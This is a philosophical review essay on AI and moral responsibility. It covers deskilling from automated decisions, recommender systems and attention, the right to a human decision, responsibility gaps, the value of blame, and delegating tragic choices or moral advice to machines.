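To illustrate how large the effect could be, suppose a caseworker decides 1,000 difficult applications for emergency payments each year, about four every working day. Her office then buys an AI system that handles 95% of them, leaving her with 50 a year, about one a week.

Suppose that in one case out of a hundred, the applicant's partner secretly controls her money, and the form does not ask about this. The caseworker used to meet ten such applicants a year. If the system takes its share of cases at random, she will now meet one every two years. Suppose also that she finds out how a decision turned out in a tenth of her cases, for instance because somebody appeals. That used to happen a hundred times a year and now happens five times.

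The change is harder on newcomers. If it takes 5,000 decisions to become good at the job, a recruit who once needed five years would now need a hundred. The office might not notice for some time, because its longer-serving staff could rely on what they had learned before the system arrived.

These figures are based on the assumption that skill depends mainly on the number of decisions. They don't measure how fast skill fades, and fifty hard cases a year might be enough to maintain it in someone who already has it. (Experiments on skill loss are relevant here, but belong with the other evidence on AI and moral judgement.) It also matters which fifty cases she gets. If the system sends her the strangest ones, she may still meet all ten of the applicants whose partners control their money, but she will have fewer ordinary cases to compare them with.

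How the office divides the work also matters. If it employs twenty such caseworkers, the system leaves them 1,000 decisions in total. The manager could give each caseworker fifty, or give all 1,000 to one and let the others go. That person would get as much practice as ever, but she would have no colleague experienced enough to tell her when she was wrong.

Closing the vulnerability gap would not solve this problem. Even if the caseworker met every applicant the system wrongly refused, and had the authority to pay them, she would still make only fifty of the original decisions herself. Vallor and McGeer both think people learn moral skills partly from each other. But in Vallor's account the teacher can be an honest colleague rather than an injured stranger, and a skill can fade even when nobody has done anything wrong and nobody is angry.

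### Noticing what matters

A caseworker can respond to an applicant's fear of her partner only if the caseworker notices it. In *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation*, Schuster and Lazar (2024) argue that paying attention well is itself a moral skill, and that the systems that choose what people see online may be weakening it.

Schuster and Lazar distinguish four ways in which attention can be morally better or worse: what a person attends to, how much, in what way, and why. If a small child is struggling in shallow water near a swimmer, he should notice her and pay enough attention to respond quickly, even if he is timing his laps. It would be better if her distress gripped him without any effort, and if he attended because she was in danger rather than because he was her babysitter and feared a lawsuit. They say that he does the right thing as long as he saves her, but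 that his attention can still reflect well or badly on him.

They also think attention can matter even when it doesn't change the outcome. A babysitter who spends the evening absorbed in her phone while the child sleeps soundly causes no harm, but she has still been negligent.

People learn this skill much as bicycle mechanics learn theirs. A mechanic who at first saw only interlocking bits of metal learns to spot worn gear teeth that will make the chain skip. A child may stare at someone in a wheelchair until adults tell her not to and she begins to notice that people dislike it. After years of such feedback, an adult can attend to the person's needs without treating the wheelchair as the main fact about them.

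Recommender systems, which select the posts and videos that online platforms show each user, can interfere with this. Platforms earn money when people stay and interact, so they train the systems to increase engagement. A man might care about a depressed friend who is posting about her divorce, yet be more likely to click on celebrity gossip, so the system will show him more gossip. Even if it reliably showed him her posts, there would still be a problem, since he might be reading them only because they appeared. Schuster and Lazar suggest asking whether he would all but forget her if she vanished from his feed, which would mean he was not being much of a friend.

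These systems also exploit people's moral reactions. Moralised content gets more engagement than neutral content, so a system can increase engagement by promoting whatever provokes outrage, whether or not the outrage is deserved. The caseworker has too little practice at moral judgement, while the angry user has plenty but gets feedback that rewards the wrong things. A rule that only kept people making moral judgements would therefore help the caseworker but not the user.

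Schuster and Lazar admit that their evidence is indirect and mostly correlational, partly, they say, because no platform at the time allowed independent researchers to run the necessary experiments. Much of their case relies on an analogy with partly automated cars, whose drivers tend to stop watching the road closely enough to step in. The analogy supports the claim that people will stop checking what a recommender system shows them, but gives much weaker support to the claim that they will become worse at noticing a friend's distress in person. The Australian National University's *TWCF Project Description* argues that the technology is too new and powerful for researchers to wait for a study that follows people over many years, and proposes philosophical analysis and psychological experiments instead. This is a good reason to start investigating early, but it doesn't make the prediction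 more likely to be true.

The same technology might also improve attention. Schuster and Lazar imagine an assistant, built on a language model, that asks users what they value, sorts online content accordingly, and nudges them when they drift from those values. Users who had to explain and revise their priorities would get some practice at setting them. But by Schuster and Lazar's reasoning, an assistant that simply got everything right might leave its users as passive as current systems do.

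### Whether freed time builds better skills

A manager who automates the caseworker's decisions could reply that the caseworker now has time for more important ones. If each decision took an hour, she has gained 950 hours a year, or about half her working time. She could visit applicants at home, hear appeals, or advise the agency on which of its rules are unfair.

Vallor takes this reply seriously. She points out that computers freed many office workers from filing and copying, and that sociologists lost interest in deskilling partly because so many people moved on to more demanding work. Wood and Rebera describe judgement as a finite resource. If they are right, someone who no longer has to make hundreds of small decisions may make better large ones.

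The reply works only if the new job gives her repeated moral decisions of her own and lets her see how they turn out. Her employer also has to let her keep the time the system saves, and an agency that bought the system to save money may prefer to cut her post. Vallor (2015), in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, sees rich possibilities for moral reskilling but concludes that market and cultural forces were not then aligned to realize them.

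The higher skill may also depend on the one the machine has replaced. Office workers could take on more interesting tasks without being good at filing, but a caseworker who advises on unfair rules draws on the thousands of applicants she has met. Her successor will have met far fewer, so the manager's reply is more convincing for people who learned the job before the machine was introduced than for those who start afterwards. Somebody would have to deliberately give newcomers the practice they would otherwise miss.

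### Bearing the moral weight

On some views, an office could keep all its staff well practised and still wrong the people it makes decisions about. In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (*Philosophy of AI*, 2026), Susienka argues that someone sentenced to life in prison, or denied insurance cover for a treatment that could save them, deserves to have that decision made and delivered by a person who appreciates what it will mean for their life. She thinks this holds even if human experts would have reached the same decision as a machine.

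Susienka's reason is that people are owed what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, the respect due to someone because they are a person. A judge shows this respect by making the sentence her own judgement, knowing what it will do to this particular defendant. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight. In her view, an AI system cannot bear that weight because it lacks self-consciousness, emotions and the human vulnerability that makes compassion possible. A clerk who reads out the system's result does not bear it either.

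Judges and doctors have duties to particular people. Susienka objects that when they hand over a decision, they fail to perform those duties, even if the decision is correct. This is not a responsibility gap, because it is clear whose duty it was.

Susienka, like Vallor and Vierkant, appeals to shared vulnerability, but for a different purpose. Vallor and Vierkant want the judge to be exposed to the defendant's reaction so that it can improve her. Susienka argues that the judge can understand what the sentence means because she is also a being who could lose her freedom or fall ill. On this view, a judge might bear the moral weight of her decision even if no defendant could ever reach her, and might fail to bear it even if she lived in fear of angry headlines.

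The arguments overlap in one place. Susienka thinks that holding each other responsible is part of how people recognise each other as moral agents. Vallor and Vierkant could use this to defend their claim that moral address matters for more than its effect on behaviour.

Susienka also argues that delegation degrades the people who delegate. She borrows the phrase "effective responsibility" from John Dewey, who thought democracies begin to fail when people feel that their contribution makes no difference. A judge who has to apply a sentencing law to one defendant after another may come to think the law is too harsh. If a machine applies it, fewer people will have occasion to question it. This argument overlaps with Vallor's because it also concerns how people's capacities change over time, and it faces the same doubts about evidence. Susienka's argument about the defendant does not depend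 on any such prediction, because if she is right, a single machine-made sentence wrongs him even if the judge loses no skill.

One of her supporting claims goes too far. She objects that AI systems judge people by statistics about others, and says that probabilities give no information about an individual case. But a doctor who gives a patient's chances of survival also relies on what happened to similar patients, and most patients would want the doctor to do so. The doctor can then ask what this patient is afraid of, and whether anything about her makes the figures misleading. The need for such questions is a reason to involve a doctor, who can ask them and still use the machine's estimate.

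Susienka concludes that people have a moral right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that public deliberation should settle which ones.

### *Magnifica Humanitas*

The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) announces a papal letter on "safeguarding the human person in the time of Artificial Intelligence". Leo signed it on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, his encyclical on the condition of workers in the industrial age. The date links AI to industrial labour as a question of how people are treated during economic change, as well as how well the machines work.

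Catholic teaching holds that human beings have dignity because God created them in his image. On this view dignity is a gift, so people do not earn it by being clever or useful or lose it through illness or crime. Readers who do not believe in God cannot accept that explanation, but they can accept many of the conclusions believers draw from it, including that a person's worth does not depend on their productivity and that nobody should be treated merely as a means. Susienka leaves the source of dignity open. She appeals to Kant's idea that each person is an end in themselves and to secular documents that affirm dignity, such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

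The religious premise does matter to the half of Susienka's argument about people who make decisions. She links a dignified life to the exercise of human capacities, which raises a difficult question about the dignity of people who have few of them, such as those with severe dementia. The Catholic account avoids this difficulty because it doesn't base dignity on capacities.

The premise that people bear the image of God settles much less about whether a human must make a particular decision. A believer could hold that every applicant for benefits bears that image and still think that the best way to honour this is to pay them promptly by computer. To derive a right to a human decision from dignity, the believer needs a further premise, such as Susienka's claim that respect requires someone to bear the moral weight. That further premise is not religious, so believers and unbelievers can argue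 about it on equal terms.

### An accurate machine or a careless official

Susienka accepts that some people would prefer an AI judge, such as someone who has suffered biased treatment in a country where officials have long applied the law unequally, and she does not want to stop them from having one. She also cites a 2021 IE University poll in which more than half of Europeans supported replacing some legislators with AI, and suspects that mistrust and social division help to explain the result. The poll is poor evidence of what people want in individual cases, since a voter who is tired of politicians may still want a human judge at her own trial.

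Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that 1,000 people apply for a benefit they are all entitled to. A careless official who barely reads the files wrongly refuses 200 of them, and a machine wrongly refuses 20. It is hard to see how dignity could be a reason to prefer the official. By Susienka's own standard, he does not bear the moral weight of his decisions, so his applicants get no recognition, and 200 of them don't get their money either. A right to a human decision would protect them only if the decision had to be conscientious, which would be much harder to enforce.

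The choice is harder if a conscientious official wrongly refuses 50 applicants. She gives all 1,000 a decision from someone who has thought about their lives, but 30 more of them go without money they are entitled to than if the machine had decided. Some applicants might think this worthwhile, though probably fewer of those who could not pay their rent. If an applicant has considered the matter and asked for the machine, it would be strange to insist on a human decision for the sake of her dignity, since respecting people normally includes respecting such choices. The applicant's dignity is therefore a better argument for giving her the option of a human decision than for banning machines. Susienka might answer that deciders have dignity too, but it seems unfair for 30 poor families to go without this money so that an official can develop morally.

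The argument is also stronger for decisions that take something from people or deny them something they need. Few people would feel that an applicant had been insulted if the machine paid her within the hour. Someone who is refused, or sentenced to prison, has better grounds for wanting to hear the decision from a person who has considered their case.

An office could try to have both by having the machine assess each application and requiring an official to adopt or reject any refusal before telling the applicant. Susienka doubts that officials would often overrule the machine, because they would be under pressure to conform. Even without that pressure, they can honestly endorse a refusal only if they can judge it. A caseworker who has made only fifty decisions in the past year may want to take responsibility for a refusal but be unable to tell whether it is right.

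## The argument that human responsibility needs no new protection

A caseworker who cannot tell whether a refusal is right is badly placed to answer for it, but her manager may be better placed. He chose the system, knew it would make some mistakes, and could have kept the old process. Many philosophers think that replies like this remove most of the worry about AI and responsibility. Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, distinguishes those who doubt that responsibility gaps exist from those who accept them but see little reason for concern. If either group is right, governments could mostly rely on their existing responsibility practices.

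### The decision to deploy

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich defends the manager's kind of responsibility with a military example. An officer orders an autonomous drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. The drone wrongly classifies a column of surrendering soldiers as a target and bombs them. On Matthias's reasoning, the officer is not responsible because she had no control over the bombing.

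Himmelreich accepts that responsibility requires control, and he defines control strictly. A person controls whether something happens if she could give an order and, in all relevantly similar situations, it would happen if she gave the order and would not happen if she didn't. By this test the officer doesn't control the attack on these particular soldiers, since in a slightly different situation the drone might have bombed someone else, or nobody. But she does control whether the drone goes out, and so whether people in the region face the risk that it will bomb the wrong people.

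Himmelreich compares the drone's officer to a killer who holds two victims and starts a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer can't control which of them dies, but nobody would accept that as an excuse. The officer, unlike the killer, meant well, so Himmelreich adds the case of a mountain-rescue commander who orders a dangerous rescue in which the climber and a ranger both die. The commander has to answer for taking the risk, even if it was a reasonable one. Whether the officer also deserves blame depends on further details, such as what she knew about the drone's reliability, though she could hardly say she didn't know it might make mistakes.

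For governance, this suggests that someone with authority should approve each deployment after seeing the test results. Good records would also help. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from the US Defense Department institute DKI APCSS, points out that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, and argues that AI systems can improve accountability by recording the information they considered and the options they rejected.

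Vallor and Vierkant could agree with nearly all of this, since they also deny that a lack of control is the main problem. They would ask what the officer can say to the dead soldiers' families. She can say that, given the tests, the risk seemed acceptable when she made her one decision, before the drone took off. Her answer would be the same whoever the drone had killed. Similarly, the official who approved the Texas eligibility system could have told Robert Austin why the state bought it, but Austin was phoning to ask why it had turned him down. Himmelreich thinks the officer is responsible for the risk and, strictly speaking, not for the bombing. The disagreement is therefore partly conceptual, about what a person who deploys a machine has to answer for.

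### Dogs and other unpredictable things

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that AI creates a responsibility gap. According to Gogoshin's summary in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (2024), he argues that people's practices of holding each other responsible are already diverse and flexible enough to include machines.

Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, thinks that a person who supervises an AI system is using it as an instrument, much as people use animals, and that people already know who is responsible in such cases. He starts from an example of Sven Nyholm's in which an adult and a child rob a bank. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, while the adult supervises and would step in with orders if necessary. The adult is clearly the responsible one. Nyholm concludes that a person who supervises an AI system is acting together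 with it, and that theories of collaboration explain why the person is responsible. Köhler agrees that the person is responsible, but he doubts that an AI system can act together with a person in the way that two friends go for a walk together.

Suppose a man's dog slips its lead and bites a child. He didn't tell it to bite and had no warning that it would, but he knew that dogs sometimes bite, and he chose to keep one. His neighbours will expect him to apologise, pay for the child's treatment and buy a muzzle. A legislature could treat AI systems the same way by requiring licences and insurance and obliging whoever keeps a system to restrain it.

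The comparison is persuasive, partly because the dog owner already meets every condition in the vulnerability argument. He lives nearby, he has to face the child's parents, and he can do something about the dog. Now suppose that one company bred the dog, another trained it, a state agency leased it, and a contractor walked it. The parents ring the agency, which refers them to the trainer. We can see what has gone wrong without a new concept of responsibility. The owner of the small travel firm is like the dog owner, while Texas was more like the agency. How far existing practices can be extended depends largely on how many deployers resemble each of them, which is an empirical question. Köhler is also considering systems that somebody supervises and can stop. Supervising and stopping a system is harder in Matthias's cases, where the machine changes its own rules while in use and nobody can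 predict what it will do.

### Too many people to ask

With four organisations behind a single dog, one could also say that the parents have plenty of people to question. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI produces an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap. By responsibility he means answerability, and he thinks that two conditions are together enough to make a person answerable for a harm:

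1. The person caused the harm or contributed to causing it.
2. The person had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

The person need not have done anything wrong. Kiener's model is Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Kiener explains why the driver owes the parents anything by borrowing an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason doesn't disappear when someone fails to do what it favours. A father who can't take his children to the beach today has reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to say sorry. The driver had reason not to hit pedestrians, and now that he has hit one, the next best thing is to face the parents, tell them what happened and assure them that he had been careful. Dismissing the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him would insult them.

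Other philosophers disagree. David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and the accident does not reflect the driver's judgement. Kiener admits that he has no conclusive argument, and offers his account as the best explanation of what people expect of the driver.

He applies it to a self-driving car. Carol designed the software to speed up the car when the sensors detect a clear road, but it occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well on wet surfaces. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Suppose the car injures a pedestrian. Carol and Dan meet the first condition because they both contributed to the injury, and the second because engineers and car owners each have a duty to guard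 against crashes. They therefore both owe the pedestrian an answer, and so may testers, regulators and the people who designed the car's warnings. Sharing responsibility doesn't divide it into smaller pieces. Someone who contributed little still has a duty to answer, though that duty might be less pressing, or the pedestrian might have reason to approach somebody else first.

Kiener recognises that having so many responsible people creates a problem, because nobody can hold all of them to account after each crash and it would be unjust to pick a few arbitrarily. He suggests that somebody involved could volunteer, which would give others permission to hold that person answerable. A government that accepted his argument would only have to organise the responsibility that already exists, perhaps by requiring each manufacturer to appoint someone to answer for crashes.

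### Naming someone and changing someone

Suppose the car's manufacturer appoints Ruth to visit the injured person after each crash, explain what happened and apologise sincerely. Kiener says that when it is clear nobody was at fault, a sufficient answer can be as short as "I did my best, but I failed, and that failure was beyond my control." Ruth could truthfully say something like this on the company's behalf forty times a year. But because she has no authority over the software and Carol never hears about the visits, the next car will still speed up in the fog, even though the pedestrian can name the person who answers for the crash.

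The reverse can also happen. Carol might read an anonymous report of the crash, feel terrible, and spend a month improving how the software handles fog. This makes her a better engineer and perhaps a better person, but nobody has answered the pedestrian, who doesn't know that Carol exists.

Saying that someone owes an answer is therefore different from saying that giving it will change them. Kiener's two conditions support only the first claim. Vallor and Vierkant need the second, because on the agency cultivation model we hold people responsible in order to make them better moral agents. An inspector could check a register to see whether a company has appointed someone like Ruth, but finding out whether her visits had affected anyone's decisions would take much more work.

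Kiener needn't regard this as a failure. The lorry driver has no fault to correct, but he still owes the parents an answer out of respect, even if they already know he was driving carefully. This is mainly a disagreement about values, over whether answering matters chiefly for the person harmed or also for what it does to the person who answers. Answering could matter for both reasons. Ruth's pedestrian is much better off than Austin was, because someone came to see her.

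But if change also matters, Kiener's first condition leaves out some of the people with the most to learn. In another of his examples, a glitch in Dan's settings makes the car accelerate. Carol had built a backup safety system with a fault that would have made the car accelerate if Dan's settings hadn't. Kiener concludes that only Dan has to answer, because Carol's system played no part in what happened. That may be fair to Carol, but it means she doesn't have to answer for a fault that is still in her system.

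### An old problem with organisations

Llorca Albareda (2024), in *Uncovering the Gap*, argues that the supposed responsibility gap reduces to problems philosophers already knew about, so AI requires no new theory of responsibility. On this view, if an AI system can't be responsible, a harm it causes is a case of many hands, in which many people contributed to the outcome. This holds even if the system counts as a moral agent in some weaker sense. If the system can be responsible, the right model is a collective agent, such as a company that can be responsible as a whole.

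Llorca Albareda does think that AI makes people answerable for new kinds of thing, such as huge databases and the criteria used to train an algorithm, and that AI systems are more numerous and widespread than earlier technologies. But if the underlying problem is old, lawmakers might do better to strengthen the rules that make organisations answer for their decisions than to write separate rules for AI.

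The disagreement here is smaller than it seems, because Vallor and Vierkant already describe the vulnerability gap as a more complex version of a familiar failure in bureaucracies. They can reply that the problem's age does not mean it has been solved. People were getting lost in the telephone systems of large organisations long before machine learning, and complaints offices and courts did not end this. The remaining dispute is a factual one about whether those remedies can cope when one system makes thousands of decisions a day. Llorca Albareda's own point about the number of AI systems is a reason to doubt that they can.

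### Blaming the machine

Most of these writers assume that an AI system cannot itself be responsible. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, challenge that assumption with a story about two taxis. Travis, a human driver who cares only about profit, comes across a man lying in a dark, narrow lane. He can't drive around him, turning back would take too long, and nobody is watching, so Travis runs him over. Tesber is a self-driving taxi whose only goal on the road is to maximise profit. In the same lane, it calculates that running the man over is the most efficient option, and does so. Most people would call Travis ruthless, and Altehenger and colleagues think the judgement fits Tesber too.

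Altehenger and colleagues rely on Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's theory that someone is blameworthy for an act if it happened because they lacked a desire for something good. Travis has no desire to avoid killing people. Tesber can lack that desire in the same sense only if it is the kind of thing that can have desires, so they turn to theories of what desires are. On one of these, to desire something for its own sake is to have a learning system that treats it as a reward. Tesber's learning system treats profit as a reward, but not the avoidance of killing.

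The missing desire must also explain what Tesber did. We can explain a failed harvest by the lack of rain, but not by the absence of aliens who give eternal life to every creature on Earth. Such aliens would also have saved the harvest, but that possibility is too remote. Tesber's engineers could easily have given it a desire to avoid killing people, and then it would have stopped, so the lack of this desire explains the man's death. A toddler could not so easily have had such a sophisticated desire, so Altehenger and colleagues can avoid concluding that toddlers are blameworthy in the same way.

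They defend only a limited kind of blame, which consists of judging Tesber ruthless and disapproving of what it did. It involves no resentment, and it does not imply that anyone should punish Tesber or that Tesber owes anyone an explanation. They still want strong incentives for safety and compensation for victims. The dead man's family could therefore name Tesber as the culprit, but Tesber could not answer them or feel ashamed. Vallor and Vierkant could accept this argument as a proposal about how to use the word "blameworthy" and still say that the vulnerability gap is as wide as before.

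One of its supporting points does bear on human agency. Altehenger and colleagues suggest that calling Tesber ruthless can start a conversation among people about what was wrong with its behaviour, and that such conversations make people better at responding to moral reasons. This seems right as long as the people who gave Tesber its goal take part, but their employer might prefer to keep the discussion on Tesber.

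### Gaps that do no harm

Peter Königs grants that AI may create responsibility gaps but thinks they are little cause for worry. Champagne (2025) quotes his reasons at length, to criticise them, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*. Königs thinks a gap can plausibly arise only when nobody was careless or malicious. If an engineer skips a safety test, she is to blame for the result, however autonomous the machine is. People therefore keep their usual reasons to be careful, and the only harms for which nobody is to blame are those that careful people failed to prevent. On this view, ordinary rules against negligence would be enough.

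Champagne objects that responsibility gaps are bad by definition. He thinks someone who accepts them with indifference has misunderstood the term, just as someone who says that calamities happen but don't bother anyone has misunderstood the word "calamity". Königs had anticipated this objection, and says he would deny that there are any gaps if the definition required them to be a problem. Little therefore depends on the definition, since an accident for which nobody is to blame is just as good or bad whatever philosophers call it. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the concept is defective and proposes replacing it with two more precise ones.

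Champagne also makes an argument about incentives. He says that if a machine is truly autonomous, nothing links its makers to what it does, so nobody could show that they had been negligent, whether Disney or the Taliban had built it. If this were true, Königs would be wrong to think that people keep their reasons to be careful. But Champagne means autonomy in a strict sense that resembles free will, and it is doubtful that any machine produced by training has it. How a company trains a machine affects how often it hurts people, even if nobody can predict whom it will hurt. Champagne also wants the people who release such machines to answer for doing so, which is close to what Himmelreich proposed.

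Königs measures how bad a gap is by the harm that better incentives would have prevented. A better reply for a defender of the vulnerability argument is that people hurt in accidents that nobody could have prevented may still want someone to answer them, as the lorry driver answers the parents, and whoever might have done so misses a chance to learn from it. This loss is small if such accidents are rare, but it could be large if AI systems cause many serious harms without anyone being negligent. Even if the two sides agreed on how common such harms are, they might disagree about whether anything is lost when the total amount of harm stays the same. John Danaher goes further than Königs and welcomes some gaps, because delegating a hard choice can relieve people of part of its moral and psychological burden.

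### Whether blame is worth saving

Gogoshin asks what people would lose if their practices of praise and blame stopped working around AI. These practices are supposed to bring two main benefits. They should prevent harm by encouraging people to behave responsibly, and they should get people who have done harm to repair it by apologising, making amends and reforming themselves. Both benefits help people trust each other and cooperate. Gogoshin argues that praise and blame are not very good at producing either one.

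Blame can teach people to avoid blame. A driver may keep to the speed limit because he fears a fine, without caring any more about pedestrians. People who are blamed for things they can't control may become helpless and apathetic. People from troubled or poor backgrounds are often less able to make the amends others demand, and then face more blame for failing to do so. Gogoshin also cites research suggesting that blame makes it harder for people who misuse drugs to change their behaviour. McGeer's exchange of resentment, remorse and forgiveness requires a critic who is right about what happened and expresses resentment in proportion to it, and a wrongdoer who is ready to listen. Gogoshin thinks real exchanges are rarely like this, and that even an ideal one might not make anybody more sensitive to moral reasons.

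As an alternative, she describes Toyota's approach, following an account by the philosopher Bruce Waller. In its early days, Toyota punished individual workers for mistakes on the assembly line. Workers hid small problems until they became large ones, and the cars were notoriously bad. The company then stopped blaming individuals, treated anyone who reported a problem as a valuable contributor, and looked for causes in the production process. It became known for high quality. Waller reports that errors in air traffic control also fell dramatically after a similar change.

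Gogoshin would bring the same attitude to AI and put most of the effort into decisions made before deployment. Everyone with a legitimate stake in a system would have to endorse its use, knowing what it does and how often and how badly it fails. Their consent would depend on whether the system was necessary and served the public interest. When it failed, people would try to improve it instead of looking for someone to blame. She admits that this is an ideal and leaves open who counts as a legitimate stakeholder.

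Of these arguments, this one is the most serious threat to Vallor and Vierkant's position because it judges responsibility practices by their own standard. If blame makes people worse moral agents, the agency cultivation model itself gives a reason to stop blaming them. Whether blame has this effect is an empirical question that Gogoshin's evidence settles only in part. Findings about drug users may not apply to software engineers, and Toyota's record shows that its cars improved, but not that its workers became better at moral judgement.

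The Toyota story also fits the vulnerability argument better than Gogoshin suggests. Waller says that workers began to admit problems openly, and that managers began to listen and treat them with respect. That sounds like people answering to one another without the fear of losing their jobs. Vallor and Vierkant could drop the penalties from their argument and keep the rest of it. But Toyota's workers were answering to their colleagues, not to customers who had bought defective cars.

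Prior consent has a similar limit. Suppose Texas had told benefit claimants in advance that its new system would wrongly refuse two eligible people in every hundred, and they had agreed because the old process was worse. Austin might still have been one of those refused, phoning an office where nobody could help him. Gogoshin could reply that a well-designed system would include a quick appeal, which can work without anybody feeling ashamed. An appeal that got him paid the next day would have removed most of the harm. But the state might also have owed him a conversation with somebody who understood what the refusal had done to his family. *Responsibility gaps and technology* identifies the significance of the reactive attitudes as one of the key open questions in this debate. Data on error rates cannot answer it, because people who agreed on all the data could still disagree about what Austin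 was owed.

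## The argument that delegation can improve moral life

Robert Austin and his daughter qualified for their benefits, so refusing them was a mistake. Other decisions wrong a person even when nobody makes a mistake. A doctor who has one ventilator and two patients who need it will fail one of them whatever she does. Danaher (2022) argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that people should sometimes hand such choices to a machine and accept that nobody is responsible for the outcome.

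### Tragic choices

Danaher calls a choice tragic when moral obligations conflict and no decision can satisfy them all. Some philosophers deny that such choices exist. Suppose the doctor's patients are 80 and 50 years old. On one view, she has no duty to save both, because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. On another, she has a duty to save whichever patient would gain more years of healthy life, and this duty cancels her duty to save the other patient.

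Danaher thinks neither argument fits what the doctor would feel afterwards, and he uses Bernard Williams's work to explain why. A man who believes he got married on a Friday will drop the belief once he checks a calendar and sees it was a Saturday. But if he wants to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York, and picks Aruba, he may still wish he had seen New York. Williams thought moral conflicts were like this conflict between desires. The doctor who saves the younger patient still feels that she failed the older one, and since every person is unique, saving one doesn't make up for losing the other.

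People cope with such choices in three main ways, all of which have drawbacks. The doctor could persuade herself that she did nothing regrettable. That would spare her distress, but this self-deception might not last. She could make the choice and live with it, which would exercise her moral agency but might leave her with guilt, and with blame from people who would have chosen differently. Or she could let someone else choose, as two farmers do when they ask an arbitrator to divide a disputed field. This moves the burden onto another person, who may suffer more. Facebook's content moderators, for example, look at traumatic material so that users don't have to.

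Danaher thinks it is safe to assume that today's machines have no feelings, so a machine could weigh the patients' claims without suffering. But the doctor benefits only if people stop expecting a human to take responsibility for the choice, which is why Danaher welcomes a responsibility gap here. He limits the argument to tragic choices, and to machines that people have good reason to think are reliable and take account of the competing moral claims. He also admits that people who delegate too readily may lose their moral agency through disuse.

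Like an AI system, a coin would not suffer from making a hard choice. Danaher accepts that drawing lots can be a good way to decide which of three sailors must leave a sinking raft. But an official who divides a health budget between hospitals has to compare many claims of different weight, and a lottery would ignore those differences.

Ezio Di Nucci objects that officials who let a machine divide the budget remain as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that people can be blameless for appointing a good arbitrator, whatever the arbitrator decides. He also thinks it is often unfair to hold anyone responsible for the outcome of a tragic choice, whether or not a machine makes it. If that is right, the hospital could stop blaming its doctors instead of delegating the choice to a machine. Danaher answers that people are used to expecting someone to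 take responsibility, and that machines might be disruptive enough to break the habit.

This argument is more persuasive about the doctor than about the patient who dies. On Danaher's own account, the hospital also had a duty to that patient, and handing the choice to a machine does not fulfil it. He suggests that social insurance funds could compensate people for unexpected harms without blaming anyone. The family might also want an answer, like the parents in Kiener's example of the lorry driver, and the hospital could give them one without blaming its doctors.

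The scope of the argument is also unclear. Danaher says that tragic choices are endemic to human life and that public decisions about scarce resources often involve them. An agency could then describe almost any refusal as the tragic result of a limited budget. To prevent this, he wants people to discuss openly whether a choice really is tragic before they delegate it. Austin's case would not qualify, because the state's own rules entitled him to help.

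### Moral agents and passive recipients

About five years earlier, in *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*, Danaher argued that automation might turn people from moral agents into passive recipients of benefits. He compares such recipients to the passengers in the film *Wall-E*, who ride around a spaceship in motorised chairs while well-meaning robots feed and entertain them. The passengers could still act as moral agents, but they have little reason to.

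Danaher would not worry much about losing one activity. If cars drive themselves, people can no longer show concern for others by driving carefully, but they can show it elsewhere, perhaps even more. He fears that work, government and private life will all change together. People whose jobs disappear could turn to public life, but officials may have become what he calls a "rubber stamp" for algorithms they cannot understand or challenge. They could turn to private life, but they already let apps find them partners and nudge them to exercise.

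The two papers are consistent, since the later one says that people must balance delegation against keeping enough opportunities to exercise moral agency. But Danaher says they should find this balance case by case, which does little to address his earlier worry. Each hospital or agency might reasonably conclude that delegating one more choice does no harm, because people still have plenty of others to make. If they all reason this way, people may end up with very few choices. Someone would have to track the total, and Danaher doesn't say who.

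### Advisers that leave the choice to the user

Other philosophers want AI to advise people on moral choices instead of making those choices for them. They disagree about how much of the thinking the adviser should do. Suppose a guest who has been trying for years to be a vegetarian must decide whether to eat a meat dish offered by a generous host.

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, start from the fact that people often fall short of their own standards. Someone who cares about the environment may still throw her cup in the wrong bin because she doesn't know what it is made of. Their adviser would work much like an app for finding restaurants. The user would state her values, answer questions so that the adviser could infer them, or pick a ready-made set, such as a Catholic one. The adviser would then gather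 relevant facts, which for a choice of meal might include how the animal was raised, and compare her options with her values. It would give her a recommendation or a ranked list. Experts would build in a few limits so that it never advised killing or stealing.

The guest chooses the values and can ignore the advice, but the program does the reasoning that leads from one to the other. Giubilini and Savulescu still expect it to make her think, because some of its advice will surprise her. For example, a user who calls himself a utilitarian might be shocked to hear that he should give away half his income. He could decide to give a third instead, or conclude that he isn't a utilitarian after all.

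Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, thinks most users would be more passive than this. A user can accept a recommendation without understanding how it follows from her values, so if the program stopped working, she would decide no better than before she used it. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, illustrate the difference with an example. If Rahij tells Sonja that it is raining, she relies on his word, but if he points at the window, she sees for herself. They argue that a moral adviser improves people only if it works like pointing, since someone who merely obeys good advice has no better motives than before.

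Lara and Deckers designed their Socratic assistant to work this way. The guest has to answer first. She might say that she should eat the meat because refusing would hurt her host. The assistant could ask how she knows he would be hurt, whether she means more than mild disappointment, and whether the same reason would oblige her to eat whatever any host served. She then defends or changes her answer, and the questions continue. The assistant never recommends a choice, so she makes nearly all the judgements herself.

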